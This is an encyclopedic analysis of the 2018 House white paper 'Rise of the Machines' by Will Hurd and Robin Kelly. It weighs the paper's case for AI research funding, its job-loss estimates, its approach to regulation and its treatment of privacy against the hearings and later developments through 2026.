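# "Rise of the Machines": the 2018 Hurd–Kelly white paper on artificial intelligence

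## The white paper, its authors and the hearings behind it

*Rise of the Machines*, by Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, is a 15-page white paper on US policy toward artificial intelligence (AI). Hurd, a Republican from Texas, chaired the Subcommittee on Information Technology in the House of Representatives. Kelly, a Democrat from Illinois, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. They released the paper on 25 September 2018, after the subcommittee held three hearings titled "Game Changers" between February and April that year.

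Hurd and Kelly begin by warning that the United States could lose its lead in AI, and their chief recommendation is more federal money for research. They then discuss four problems from the hearings (lost jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use) and end by advising that regulators find out what existing law already covers before adding to it.

The white paper had no legal force, and the subcommittee behind it had limited powers. An oversight subcommittee watches how federal agencies carry out the law and spend their money. It can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and question officials in public. A typical example is the House Oversight Committee's *State of Play* (2018), a hearing that March on the administration's progress under a law for modernising government computer systems. Public questioning can put some pressure on agencies, and Hurd meant to use it for AI. At the first of the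 three hearings, recorded in full in the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's *Game Changers*, Part I (2018), he warned the agencies' chief information officers that the committee's scorecard on their technology management would soon include a question about AI.

A subcommittee cannot make law or approve spending by itself. A bill must pass both chambers of Congress and, normally, receive the president's signature. The parent committee does handle bills, and James Comer, its chairman in 2025, claimed in a *Statement for the Record* (2025) that it had "broad legislative jurisdiction over government operations". But much of AI policy lies outside government operations. At the third hearing (House Subcommittee on Information Technology, *Game Changers*, Part III, 2018), Representative Darrell Issa pointed out that any limit on companies' legal liability was a matter for the Judiciary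 Committee. So Hurd and Kelly could only urge the Senate to pass an open-data bill that the House had already approved, and they closed by asking every other committee in Congress to examine AI in its own field.

### The three "Game Changers" hearings

The first hearing, on 14 February 2018, was a primer. The House Oversight Committee wrote in its notice for *Game Changers*, Part I (2018) that the hearing aimed to increase understanding of AI and to discuss its uses, the barriers to adopting it and what government might gain from it. Two of the four witnesses came from chip companies. Amir Khosrowshahi was chief technology officer of Intel's AI products group, and Ian Buck ran the accelerated computing business at NVIDIA, whose graphics processors do much of the computation in AI. The other two were Charles Isbell, executive associate dean of computing at Georgia Tech, and Oren Etzioni, head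 of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory backed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

Hurd opened with rivalry between nations, calling dominance in AI "a guaranteed leg up in the realm of geopolitics and economics", and said the series should establish what it would take for the United States to stay ahead. Hurd also wanted the government to use AI to defend infrastructure and do more with less money. Kelly began with medicine, admitted to being nervous about self-driving cars, and then discussed who builds AI systems and the people they are used to judge. Kelly noted that women made up about 18 percent of computer science graduates and 11 percent of engineers in the field, and that banks, benefit offices and courts were already using algorithms whose workings outsiders could not see.

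Three weeks later, on 7 March, government officials testified. According to the House Oversight Committee's notice for *Game Changers*, Part II (2018), the hearing would examine how agencies could adopt AI to make services to citizens more effective and efficient. John Everett came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, and James Kurose from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities. Douglas Maughan worked in the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Keith Nakasone was from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use to buy goods and services.

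Hurd admitted he had expected to find little use of AI in the federal government, but witnesses in the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's *Game Changers*, Part II (2018), reported some. The NSF was trying out clustering software to help its staff choose reviewers for grant proposals. DHS had developed a machine-learning filter that could block more than 120,000 nuisance calls a month, and GSA was piloting a tool that checked whether contract notices complied with the rules. These modest, clerical uses are useful context for the white paper's discussion of what AI might do for government.

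Hurd opened that hearing by announcing three aims for AI in government, but he numbered only two, in speech and in his written *Opening Statement* (2018). The first was to make dealings with the government quicker, cheaper and more secure, and the second was to save public money. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, took the third to be American leadership, which is a fair reading of what Hurd said next. Kelly's opening was sharper. Using charts, she attacked President Trump's proposed cuts to civilian research, warned that China was about to overtake the United States in research spending, and blamed the administration's "hostility to immigrants" for driving talent away.

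The third hearing, on 18 April, dealt with policy. According to the House Oversight Committee's notice for *Game Changers*, Part III (2018), the central question of the whole series was the proper role of government. The witnesses were Gary Shapiro, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body; Jack Clark, strategy and communications director at OpenAI, then a nonprofit; Terah Lyons, executive director of the Partnership on AI, which brings technology companies together with universities and civil-society groups; and Ben Buchanan, a postdoctoral fellow working on cybersecurity at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs.

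The two opening statements were more alike this time. Hurd described both the benefits of AI, such as better-targeted cancer treatment, and the risks of faked videos and larger cyberattacks, and said that American leadership was not "a foregone conclusion". Kelly spoke mainly about personal data, a month after the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. She then discussed hacking and jobs. Hurd also promised a summary of the series "in the coming weeks", but it came out five months later.

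Hurd and Kelly got on well. Republican and Democratic staff met outside experts together, and Hurd introduced Kelly that day as "the woman, the myth, the legend". But Kelly seems to have given up some of her points for the sake of a joint text. "Rise of the Machines" leaves out what she had said about immigration and about who works in the industry. It also cites the budget request she had attacked in March as a sign that the Trump administration recognised the importance of AI.

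Four of the twelve witnesses worked for the government, and between three and five of the other eight represented industry. Khosrowshahi, Buck and Shapiro spoke for companies. Clark and Lyons are harder to classify because both worked for nonprofits, but some of the largest technology companies had founded Lyons's organisation. The committee's first announcement, two months before Shapiro testified, included a quotation from him praising the series of hearings. No witness came from a trade union, a civil rights group or a consumer organisation, although Hurd and Kelly quote a letter sent by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group.

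The balance of the panels matters most where witnesses' advice matched their interests. Intel and NVIDIA both sell processors for AI, and their witnesses both asked for more federal research money. Hurd and Kelly quote both witnesses on that point. This does not make the advice wrong. Isbell did not represent a chip company and wanted much the same thing, though universities receive a good deal of such money.

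### The setting, 2016 to 2018

The Obama administration had already published three reports on AI in late 2016: a general survey of the policy questions, a strategic plan for federal research, and a study of automation and the economy. Kurose told the March hearing that the NSF had co-chaired the group that developed the research plan. In 2017 China produced its own national plan, which Shapiro said in April was meant to create a world-leading industry worth $150 billion by 2030. Etzioni had also mentioned the plan, calling it a "blueprint" backed by billions of dollars. Hurd and Kelly never mention it, although they express fear of China throughout their paper. As evidence, they cite China's total spending on research in all fields.

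In May 2018, between the last hearing and the paper's release, the Trump White House held a summit on AI with industry and set up a Select Committee on AI to coordinate the work of federal agencies. Hurd and Kelly called these "steps in the right direction". They gave both the Obama and Trump administrations credit and pressed the Trump administration to carry out the Obama administration's recommendations.

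### Narrow and general AI

Hurd and Kelly define AI as "computational technology that works and reacts in humanlike ways". The definition fits some of their own examples badly, because software that helps radiologists find wrist fractures, places advertisements or checks a vendor's paperwork against federal databases is not very humanlike. Etzioni had warned the subcommittee in February that it is unclear where software stops and AI begins.

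"Rise of the Machines" also distinguishes between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI does a specific task, such as playing a strategic game, translating or recognising images. General AI "can accomplish more than one task" and can move between tasks by reasoning. Citing Etzioni, the paper calls general systems underdeveloped and says that all its examples concern narrow AI.

This was a fair description of the products on sale in 2018, and there was a good reason for insisting on it. Hurd had gone around the Capitol asking people what AI was, and the older ones described HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, while the younger ones named the robot in *Ex Machina*. A paper for legislators had to get past that. (Its title, which it shares with a Terminator film of 2003, cannot have helped.)

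The witnesses meant different things by generality. Etzioni had the most practical definition, a system that works across many tasks "without being retrained by hand every time". Kurose wanted machines that carry what they learn from one setting to another and eventually grasp intent and meaning, as an 18-month-old child does. Isbell's target was a machine as sophisticated as a child of three to five. The white paper puts all of these under one heading, along with the higher standard of AI that matches an adult at everything. A system could meet Etzioni's definition and still fall well short of that standard.

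At the February hearing, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had worked in MIT's AI laboratory in the 1990s, asked each witness how long it would be before a machine passed the Turing test. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Khosrowshahi said more than twenty years. Isbell joked that it would happen the day after he died. Etzioni called it "a test of human gullibility" that a machine would pass much sooner, and said true human-level intelligence was 20 or 25 years away or more. Buck compared the matter to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and, when Massie pushed for a number, said decades. In April, Lyons also guessed that more general systems were probably decades away.

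A machine passed the Turing test about seven years after the white paper. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games in which a judge chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously for up to five minutes, then had to pick the person. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, but in only 36 percent without that persona, so the result depended heavily on the persona.

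The games also lend some support to Etzioni's jibe about gullibility. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of them and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed for the human in 23 percent of its games.

Some researchers dispute the pass. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) call such claims premature. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, they followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the language model for the person. But they tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so it is hard to know whether the model or the rules made the difference. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish version of the test, judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. This met the criterion for a pass that the researchers had set in advance, although they had expected the Finnish language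 and culture to make imitation harder. But 36 games may be too few to detect a modest ability to spot the machine.

On balance, Etzioni was closer to right in that exchange, at least for short conversations. The forecasts for human-level AI run to 2038 or later, so they can't be judged yet, but generality in Etzioni's practical sense has arrived. One general-purpose language model now translates, writes software, interprets images and works through mathematics, and its users switch between these tasks by typing a new request. In the Turing test study, for example, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 its persona with a written prompt and did no retraining. By the white paper's wording, such models are general AI, or close enough to it that the distinction is no longer very useful, and Buck's Mars comparison no longer seems apt.

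Hurd and Kelly kept to narrow AI, so they left out the case of one system with many uses, which belongs to no single industry or regulator. They also left out the forecasts and most of what Clark and Buchanan had told them about AI safety, which means making sure that capable systems behave as their makers intend. They wrote that general systems are underdeveloped "at this time", but not when that might change or what would be a sign of it. Yet a few pages later they welcomed a new DARPA programme, AI Next, for research into machines that adapt to changing situations. Everett had told them in March that DARPA expected the next wave of AI to need major advances in common sense and language, which are a good part of what the witnesses meant by general AI.

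## The case for federal spending on AI research and worker training

The white paper's call for more research money rests on claims that Hurd and Kelly spread over several pages. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. The United States came to lead in AI partly because its government invested heavily in research and development (R&D).
2. American government funding has since been flat, while China's spending has grown fast.
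3. If an authoritarian country such as China or Russia overtook the United States in AI, American cybersecurity, the lawful use of AI in weapons and the American economy would all suffer.
4. So the federal government should steadily raise research spending at agencies like the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, DARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services (IARPA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA.

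The first claim is probably true, but the evidence for it is poor. Hurd and Kelly cite the $497 billion that the United States spent on R&D in 2015, more than any other country. That total covers every field of research. Businesses funded 62 percent of it and government funded about a quarter, according to the National Science Board's *Research and Development* (2018), a chapter of the statistical report that Hurd and Kelly took the figure from.

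Buck had given the subcommittee better evidence in February. According to the hearing record of the House Subcommittee on Information Technology, he said that the government paid for the first neural network in 1950, and he credited DARPA's races with America's lead in self-driving vehicles. Federal money matters most in basic research, the early stage before anyone has a product in mind. The National Science Board's *Overview of the State of the U.S. S&E Enterprise* (2018) shows that the federal government paid for 44 percent of basic research in 2015.

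Buck was also right that government funding was "relatively flat". The federal share of American R&D fell from just over 30 percent in 2010 to about a quarter in 2015, as the post-recession stimulus ran out and Congress capped spending. But total national R&D spending grew over those years, so federal funding stayed near $120 billion, a small cut after inflation.

### When China passed the United States

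Hurd and Kelly understate their own case by putting the growth in China's R&D funding between 2000 and 2015 at 200 percent, which is far too low. According to the National Science Board, China's spending rose by $376 billion over the period, to $409 billion. It therefore grew roughly twelvefold from about $33 billion, or about ninefold after inflation. A drafter may have confused spending with the share of China's economy that went to R&D, which slightly more than doubled and is the closest match to the white paper's figure.

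The more serious mistake was to treat all of this as spending on AI. Hurd and Kelly say their chart shows "China's rapidly growing investment in AI", but they never say how much either country spent on AI. The sources they cite next to the chart cover R&D of every kind. One is a statement by the National Science Board (2018), which expected China to pass the United States in total R&D by the end of that year.

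Roll Call then made this worse with the headline *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn*. The article itself doesn't support the headline, and correctly reports a forecast about research investment in general. Shapiro and Clark had both told the subcommittee in April that the United States still led in AI.

The forecast was also wrong, by about six years. In 2022 the United States still spent more on R&D than China, $923 billion to $812 billion. The gap narrowed in 2023, when China's R&D spending grew by 8.7 percent and America's by 1.7 percent (OECD, 2025). China moved ahead in 2024, with $1.028 trillion to America's $1.009 trillion, according to *Discovery* (2026), from NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistics office.

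Even that lead depends on the rate used to convert yuan into dollars. These totals use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country. The OECD (2026) warns that the adjustment is designed for whole economies, not research, and that using price comparisons from 2020 would put China at 90 to 95 percent of the American level. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States.

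Total R&D spending also doesn't show how much goes to each kind of research. In 2015 China put 84 percent of its R&D spending into developing products and processes and only 5 percent into basic research. The United States spent $84 billion on basic research, four times China's $21 billion. Basic research depends more on federal funding than other kinds of R&D do.

A direct comparison of AI spending would have been more useful, but it is hard to make. Babou and Wong, of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, knew of no persuasive argument that analysts can credibly compare U.S. and Chinese government spending on civilian AI research, because the Chinese estimates are so uncertain.

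### What losing the lead would cost

Hurd and Kelly cite Buchanan for the worry that the United States could lose a "decisive cybersecurity advantage" to other countries. In his spoken testimony, which the House Subcommittee on Information Technology published in its April record, Buchanan used nearly the same phrase to compare hackers with network defenders, not countries with each other. He said it was uncertain which side automation would give a decisive advantage in the long run. Even the leading country may not be safe if AI favours attackers, whereas a country in second place may be fairly safe if it favours defenders.

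Hurd and Kelly say that China and Russia have paid little attention to the ethics of AI in warfare and will probably not have guidelines against its more aggressive uses. That may be true, but it isn't obvious how a larger American research budget would restrain either country. Hurd came closer to an answer in an interview for Axios' *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China*, which reported that the first country to master AI would get to set international norms. Clark had argued similarly in April. He thought export controls and arms control would not work on software that runs on consumer hardware, so countries would need a shared sense of what is acceptable, and the United States was well placed to lead in developing one. But that takes diplomacy as well as research, and the white paper recommends no diplomatic steps.

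The economic claim conflates using AI with leading in it. The main example is the General Services Administration's paperwork-checking software, which would save the government the same staff time if it came from Canada. A leading country does gain more, such as the profits and skilled jobs of companies that sell AI to everyone else, but the argument needed evidence of how large that extra gain is.

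Companies do too little basic research because it tends to benefit people who didn't pay for it. That is a good reason for the recommended public funding, whether or not China is ahead. "Rise of the Machines" may present the race with China first because it is a more exciting reason.

### How much money, and for what

The white paper doesn't give a worked-out figure for annual federal spending, and neither did the witnesses when Kelly asked for one in February. Etzioni said none of them was a budget expert, then suggested "much more than China", without knowing exactly what China spent. Khosrowshahi thought that spending $6 billion instead of $3 billion would be "hugely effective". Isbell, who was talking about schools, said the right answer was ten times whatever number Kelly came up with, and that even then there would not be enough teachers.

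William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected that "Rise of the Machines" does not specify where the federal money should go. He told Axios that it should go to basic research, which companies often neglect, and to reducing the harm AI might do to society.

This was a fair criticism. The recommendation is for "a steady increase in federal R&D spending" in general, and the listed agencies also study subjects such as cancer and other planets. Congress could therefore follow it fully without spending more on AI. The list also leaves out the Department of Energy, although Buck had asked for faster supercomputers and mentioned the one at the department's Oak Ridge laboratory, which used 18,000 NVIDIA processors.

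Federal budgets for AI research rose after 2018, though the figures are patchy. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, sorts AI spending by the categories of a 2019 plan, so a comparable figure for 2018 is hard to find. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) gives a request of $1.8 billion for fiscal 2023, nearly 6 percent more than the request for 2022. *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* (Petersen, 2024) gives a request of $3.1 billion for fiscal 2024, and *We Analyzed 4,000+ AI Grants* (Griffin, 2026) reports $3.3 billion for fiscal 2025.

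These figures are presidents' requests, not money spent. Some of the increase between 2023 and 2024 may also be due to a difference in counting. NITRD separates projects that are mainly about AI from projects in other fields that include some AI, and a total can cover one group or both.

American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to NCSES, about twenty times the federal request for 2025. This strengthens Carter's point about basic research, which received only 6 percent of all business R&D spending that year. A few billion more federal dollars could change what researchers study, even though the total would barely grow.

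Federal R&D spending as a whole has not been as steady as Hurd and Kelly wanted. It reached about $190 billion in 2024, about 50 percent more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation, but business spending grew faster and the federal share of the national total fell to 19 percent. The OECD reports that the US government's R&D budget then fell by 7.9 percent in real terms in 2025. President Trump requested $181.4 billion for fiscal 2026, which the Congressional Research Service calculated was 6 percent below the estimate for the previous year.

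The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* notes that Congress gave all five agencies it examined more than Trump had requested. But lawmakers largely accepted his plan for military research, in a budget that moved money to the Pentagon from civilian agencies, which make up most of the white paper's list.

The $2 billion DARPA announced for AI Next covered existing programmes as well as the new one, so it was smaller than the figure suggested. In 2023 DARPA began a successor, AI Forward, which focused on making AI systems trustworthy.

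### Open data and prize competitions

Two other proposals would have cost much less. The first was to publish more government data. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and federal agencies hold thousands of data sets that taxpayers have already paid for. Hurd gave Axios the example of readings from a vast network of weather sensors. Khosrowshahi and Buck asked for open data in February, and Khosrowshahi endorsed the OPEN Government Data Act, a bill requiring agencies to make their non-sensitive data freely available to the public.

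The OPEN Government Data Act is the clearest case of Congress doing what the white paper asked. Lawmakers passed it in December 2018 as part of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, and President Trump signed it in January 2019. The House had already approved the bill unanimously in 2017, so the white paper probably deserves little of the credit. Hurd and Kelly also wanted the administration to carry it out "as quickly as possible", but the White House budget office didn't issue its main guidance to agencies on the open-data provisions until January 2025, six years after the signing.

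The second proposal was a prize competition modelled on DARPA's Grand Challenges. In 2004, for the first challenge, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose car could drive itself across a desert course from California to Nevada. No car finished, and the best covered 7.5 miles. Eighteen months later, five cars completed a 132-mile course, the fastest in a little under seven hours. Of the 195 teams that entered, only 23 started the final, but the white paper compares the five finishers with all "195 competing teams".

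A prize contest suits a small budget because the organiser pays only for success and the losing teams cover most of their own costs. The desert race worked partly because it was easy to check whether a car had finished the course. Hurd and Kelly ask for a challenge "using data to solve a problem" but don't specify the problem.

In April, Clark had called for many competitions, each addressing a particular agency's problems, such as veterans' health care or environmental decline after extreme weather. He also saw the competitions as a way for the government to measure what AI could do before its effects reached everyone else.

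DARPA continued to run such contests. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help, and the winners of the August 2025 final received $4 million. This is very close to what the white paper proposed, but DARPA had been holding competitions for years and needed no prompting. Hurd and Kelly quote the website of a DARPA contest on sharing radio frequencies that was already under way in 2018, but they don't mention that it was a competition.

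### Jobs at risk

The white paper also calls for spending on workers. Hurd and Kelly cite three estimates of how many jobs AI and automation might affect: 47 percent of American employment, up to a third of the American and German workforces, and 14 percent of jobs in OECD countries. They describe the first as possibly "higher" than the second, but the three estimates don't measure the same thing.

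The 47 percent figure comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on ratings of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. They called an occupation high-risk if the model gave it a probability of automation above 70 percent, and 47 percent of American workers were in such occupations.

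The OECD's researchers used the same 70 percent threshold in 2018 but looked at individual jobs, using a survey that asked workers in 32 countries what they did at work. People with the same job title often do different things, and many in "automatable" occupations spent part of their time persuading, teaching or solving unusual problems. That accounts for much of the drop from 47 percent to 14 percent, although the researchers also found that about another third of jobs could change substantially.

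The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, instead estimated in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) how many people might have to change occupation by 2030. Its figure of "up to" a third is the top of its range, which assumes that companies adopt automation quickly.

The Oxford and OECD numbers are estimates of what machines could do, not forecasts of unemployment. Employers may find the machines too expensive, or customers may prefer a person. Workers may keep their jobs but do different tasks, and new jobs may appear elsewhere. Isbell told the subcommittee that AI would replace many, but not all, of the country's three million truck and taxi drivers and three million cashiers.

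The OECD study gives a lower estimate of the same risk than the other two. It doesn't show that AI can "improve and increase jobs", although Hurd and Kelly cite it as a sign of this. Their better evidence is a Deloitte study of 140 years of British census data, which found that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed. This is reassuring about the long run, but less so about the span of one working life. The white paper omits two studies that Buchanan had mentioned to the subcommittee, by MIT economists as he recalled, in which new jobs did not quickly replace the lost ones.

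Clark told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that he had no good economic model of how many jobs a manufacturing region would lose if a new industrial robot arrived, only an intuition that it would lose some. Without such predictions, he said, the government could not direct retraining money to where it would make a difference. Khosrowshahi had asked Congress to consider the AI JOBS Act, which would have required the Labor Department to study the question. The bill never became law, and the white paper doesn't mention it.

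### The training remedy

Hurd and Kelly conclude that all the studies support more investment in education and retraining. They want public agencies at every level to work out strategies with employers, unions and schools, and they want the federal government to set an example by teaching AI skills to its own staff. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring AI training for some of these employees, those who work on buying and managing technology.

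The proposal is vague about who needs training. A cashier who loses a job to a machine has different needs from a graduate student learning to build one. The research budget helps graduate students. Hurd and Kelly point out that grants pay for them, and according to NCSES, the National Science Foundation supported nearly 4,000 in mathematics and computer science in 2024. For workers who lose their jobs, the proposal includes no programme, no funding figure and no evidence about which kinds of retraining work. Shapiro had warned in April that much of what worked in the past would not work in future.

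In the data so far, AI's effects on employment look small overall but possibly serious for some beginners. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found no clear disruption to the mix of American occupations in the nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched surveys of Danish workers with official records and found no measurable effect on pay or hours, even in occupations where many people used chatbots.

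Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked at younger workers separately in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The three results are compatible, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce and a drop among them can have little effect on the average. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of the drop, though the researchers tried to account for both. All three studies use data from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have become much more capable since.

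Software developers were among the young workers who lost the most ground. Frey and Osborne had rated people who write applications as one of the safer groups, with about a 4 percent chance of automation, compared with 97 percent for cashiers. Buchanan made a better guess in April 2018, when he expected repetitive work to be automated first, including work that takes "intellectual fire power". The developers' losses raise doubts about the white paper's remedy, because young programmers already have much of the technical training Hurd and Kelly wanted other workers to get.

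## Privacy, bias, malicious use and the approach to regulation

On research and training, the white paper urged the government to do more. On regulation, Hurd and Kelly mostly wanted it to hold back. They advise regulators to take any new risk from AI through three questions, in order:

1. Does existing law already cover the risk?
2. If so, does that law deal with it adequately?
3. If not, what should the government change or add?

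Applying existing law first has some obvious merits. A bank that refuses loans to people because of their race breaks the law whether or not a computer made the decision, and a second law on AI lending might only create disputes about which law applies. The rule also fits Etzioni's testimony to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology in February, in which he opposed regulating AI as a field and preferred rules for particular uses, such as self-driving cars or a talking Barbie that might pass on what a child tells it.

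"Rise of the Machines" takes internet policy in the 1990s as its model for regulating AI. President Clinton told his administration then to "do nothing that undermines the capacity of emerging technologies". But Congress was less hands-off. In 1998 it passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, one of the white paper's two examples of restraint, in the same spending law as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which put new duties on websites.

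The second question is harder, and "Rise of the Machines" gives no test for "adequately" and doesn't specify who should decide or by when. In practice the rule favours inaction, because nothing changes if an agency never asks.

Clark had told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology in April that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient" because the technology was developing too quickly. This is an objection to relying on current law, but his main remedy was norms, such as an expectation that researchers assess the possible harms of their work as well as the benefits. He also thought better measurement would let the government make "the appropriate regulations before harm occurs".

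Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned Axios that "a completely hands-off approach" would lead to problems like those of social media. He agreed that it was early for rules in general but saw promise in laws requiring notice when AI imitates a human, as Google's Duplex did when it phoned businesses. California's governor signed such a law three days after the white paper came out, though it covered only bots that mislead people online to sell something or influence a vote.

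### Standards before regulation

Hurd and Kelly also write that, "at minimum", a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products should come before any new regulation, which is a stricter condition than the three questions. They expect the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, to have a key role.

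This condition has some merit. A law that requires AI to be "safe" is hard to enforce if nobody can measure safety, and Clark had asked for a "measurement moonshot" for similar reasons. But many useful rules don't need such a standard. To enforce Scharre's disclosure law, an official only has to find out whether the company told people they were talking to a machine. The condition also gives companies that don't want regulation a reason not to agree on a standard. Buchanan worried instead that everyone would agree too soon. When Issa proposed limiting the liability of companies that follow best practices, Buchanan answered that existing practices were far from good enough and that Congress should not lock them in.

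NIST did become the main agency for this work. At Congress's direction, it published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The framework lists qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security and fairness, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The Biden administration then created an AI Safety Institute at NIST. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

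The centre has since changed its name again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" or "SI". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in NIST's new documents it means AI.

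According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre now helps industry write voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with developers to test their systems. It concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It can't require a company to do anything.

There is still no agreed measure of safety. NIST calls AI measurement science "an emerging field", and one of its open questions is what current tests measure. NIST (2026) reported in February a "preliminary consensus" among members of an international network on how to run automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is draft guidance on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than without it, and is open for comment until February 2027.

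The finished work tends to be narrow. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test that covers only risks in chemistry. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a testing programme, launched in July, that begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety and compares systems' performance rather than their safety. Practitioners quoted in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly ask for guidance on how to monitor systems already in use.

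Better tests may not be enough. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes what evaluators can measure directly, like accuracy on textbook algebra questions, from abstract qualities like trustworthiness, which they must first define and then measure through indirect indicators. Safety is surely one of these abstract qualities, so people who define it differently will keep disagreeing about how to measure it.

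The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on outside testers the companies choose. This is slightly overstated, because NIST's centre publishes its own evaluations of models, including several Chinese ones. But buyers and courts have no standard for comparing all these results.

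Hurd and Kelly also wanted a common taxonomy of AI's skills and uses. NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy in November, but it classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. So, taken literally, the white paper's condition would still block every new AI regulation eight years later.

### Privacy

On privacy, "Rise of the Machines" again starts with existing law. It recommends that agencies work out how current privacy laws, regulations and court decisions apply to AI, and update their regulations where necessary. Hurd and Kelly don't do this for their own two examples, though it is easy to do.

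The first example is the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit reporting company, in which hackers took the personal data of about 145.5 million Americans. Equifax had failed to fix a known flaw in ordinary web software, so this was not an AI failure. But the case supports Buchanan's point that large stores of personal data are dangerous to keep, and AI gives companies a reason to keep more.

Existing law covered Equifax through a data security rule under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which the white paper lists. It is doubtful that the law was adequate, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforced the rule, could not fine a company for a first violation. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, another federal agency and the states. The FTC tightened the rule in 2021, but only Congress could give it the power to impose those fines.

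Smart speakers are the second example, and the answer differs for children and adults. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the government accused it of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely, in breach of the 1998 children's privacy act. In 2025 the FTC updated its rules under that act to cover voiceprints, and said companies need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to others for training AI. This is the kind of update Hurd and Kelly had in mind. For adults, the FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers or treats them unfairly, but no general federal law limits how long a company may keep a recording.

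*Rise of the Machines* also asks whether police could use such recordings as evidence. The Supreme Court had ruled on a related question three months earlier, in *Carpenter v. United States*, holding that police generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history from the phone company. Hurd and Kelly tell agencies to review court decisions but don't mention this one.

Congress has not passed a general privacy law. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor, and another attempt stalled in 2024. Americans still rely on federal laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records, and on general privacy laws in about twenty states.

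Buchanan had also suggested technical protections, which the white paper reduces to a remark that companies need "more stringent safeguards". One was to process data on the user's device, so that it never reaches a central store. Another was differential privacy, which adds random noise to people's data so that the totals stay useful but individual records reveal little.

His example was a survey asking members of Congress whether they had ever committed a crime. Each member flips a coin. On heads, the member answers truthfully. On tails, the member flips again and lets the second coin decide the answer. (Kelly and Hurd both put it on the record that they had not committed a crime.)

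Suppose 400 people take part and 120 of them, or 30 percent, answer yes. About 200 got tails on the first flip, and about 100 of those said yes because of the second coin. The other 20 yeses came from the 200 people who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 10 percent. In general, the share of yes answers is half the true share plus 25 percentage points.

A single yes doesn't show whether that person committed a crime, but it makes guilt more likely. A guilty person says yes three times in four and an innocent person one time in four, so if 10 percent of the group are guilty, someone who says yes has a 25 percent chance of being guilty. More noise would hide more about each person but make the estimate less accurate.

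The method also needs a lot of people. With all 535 members of Congress, the coins alone could easily move the estimate 7 percentage points either way. With a million people, the error would usually be less than a fifth of a point.

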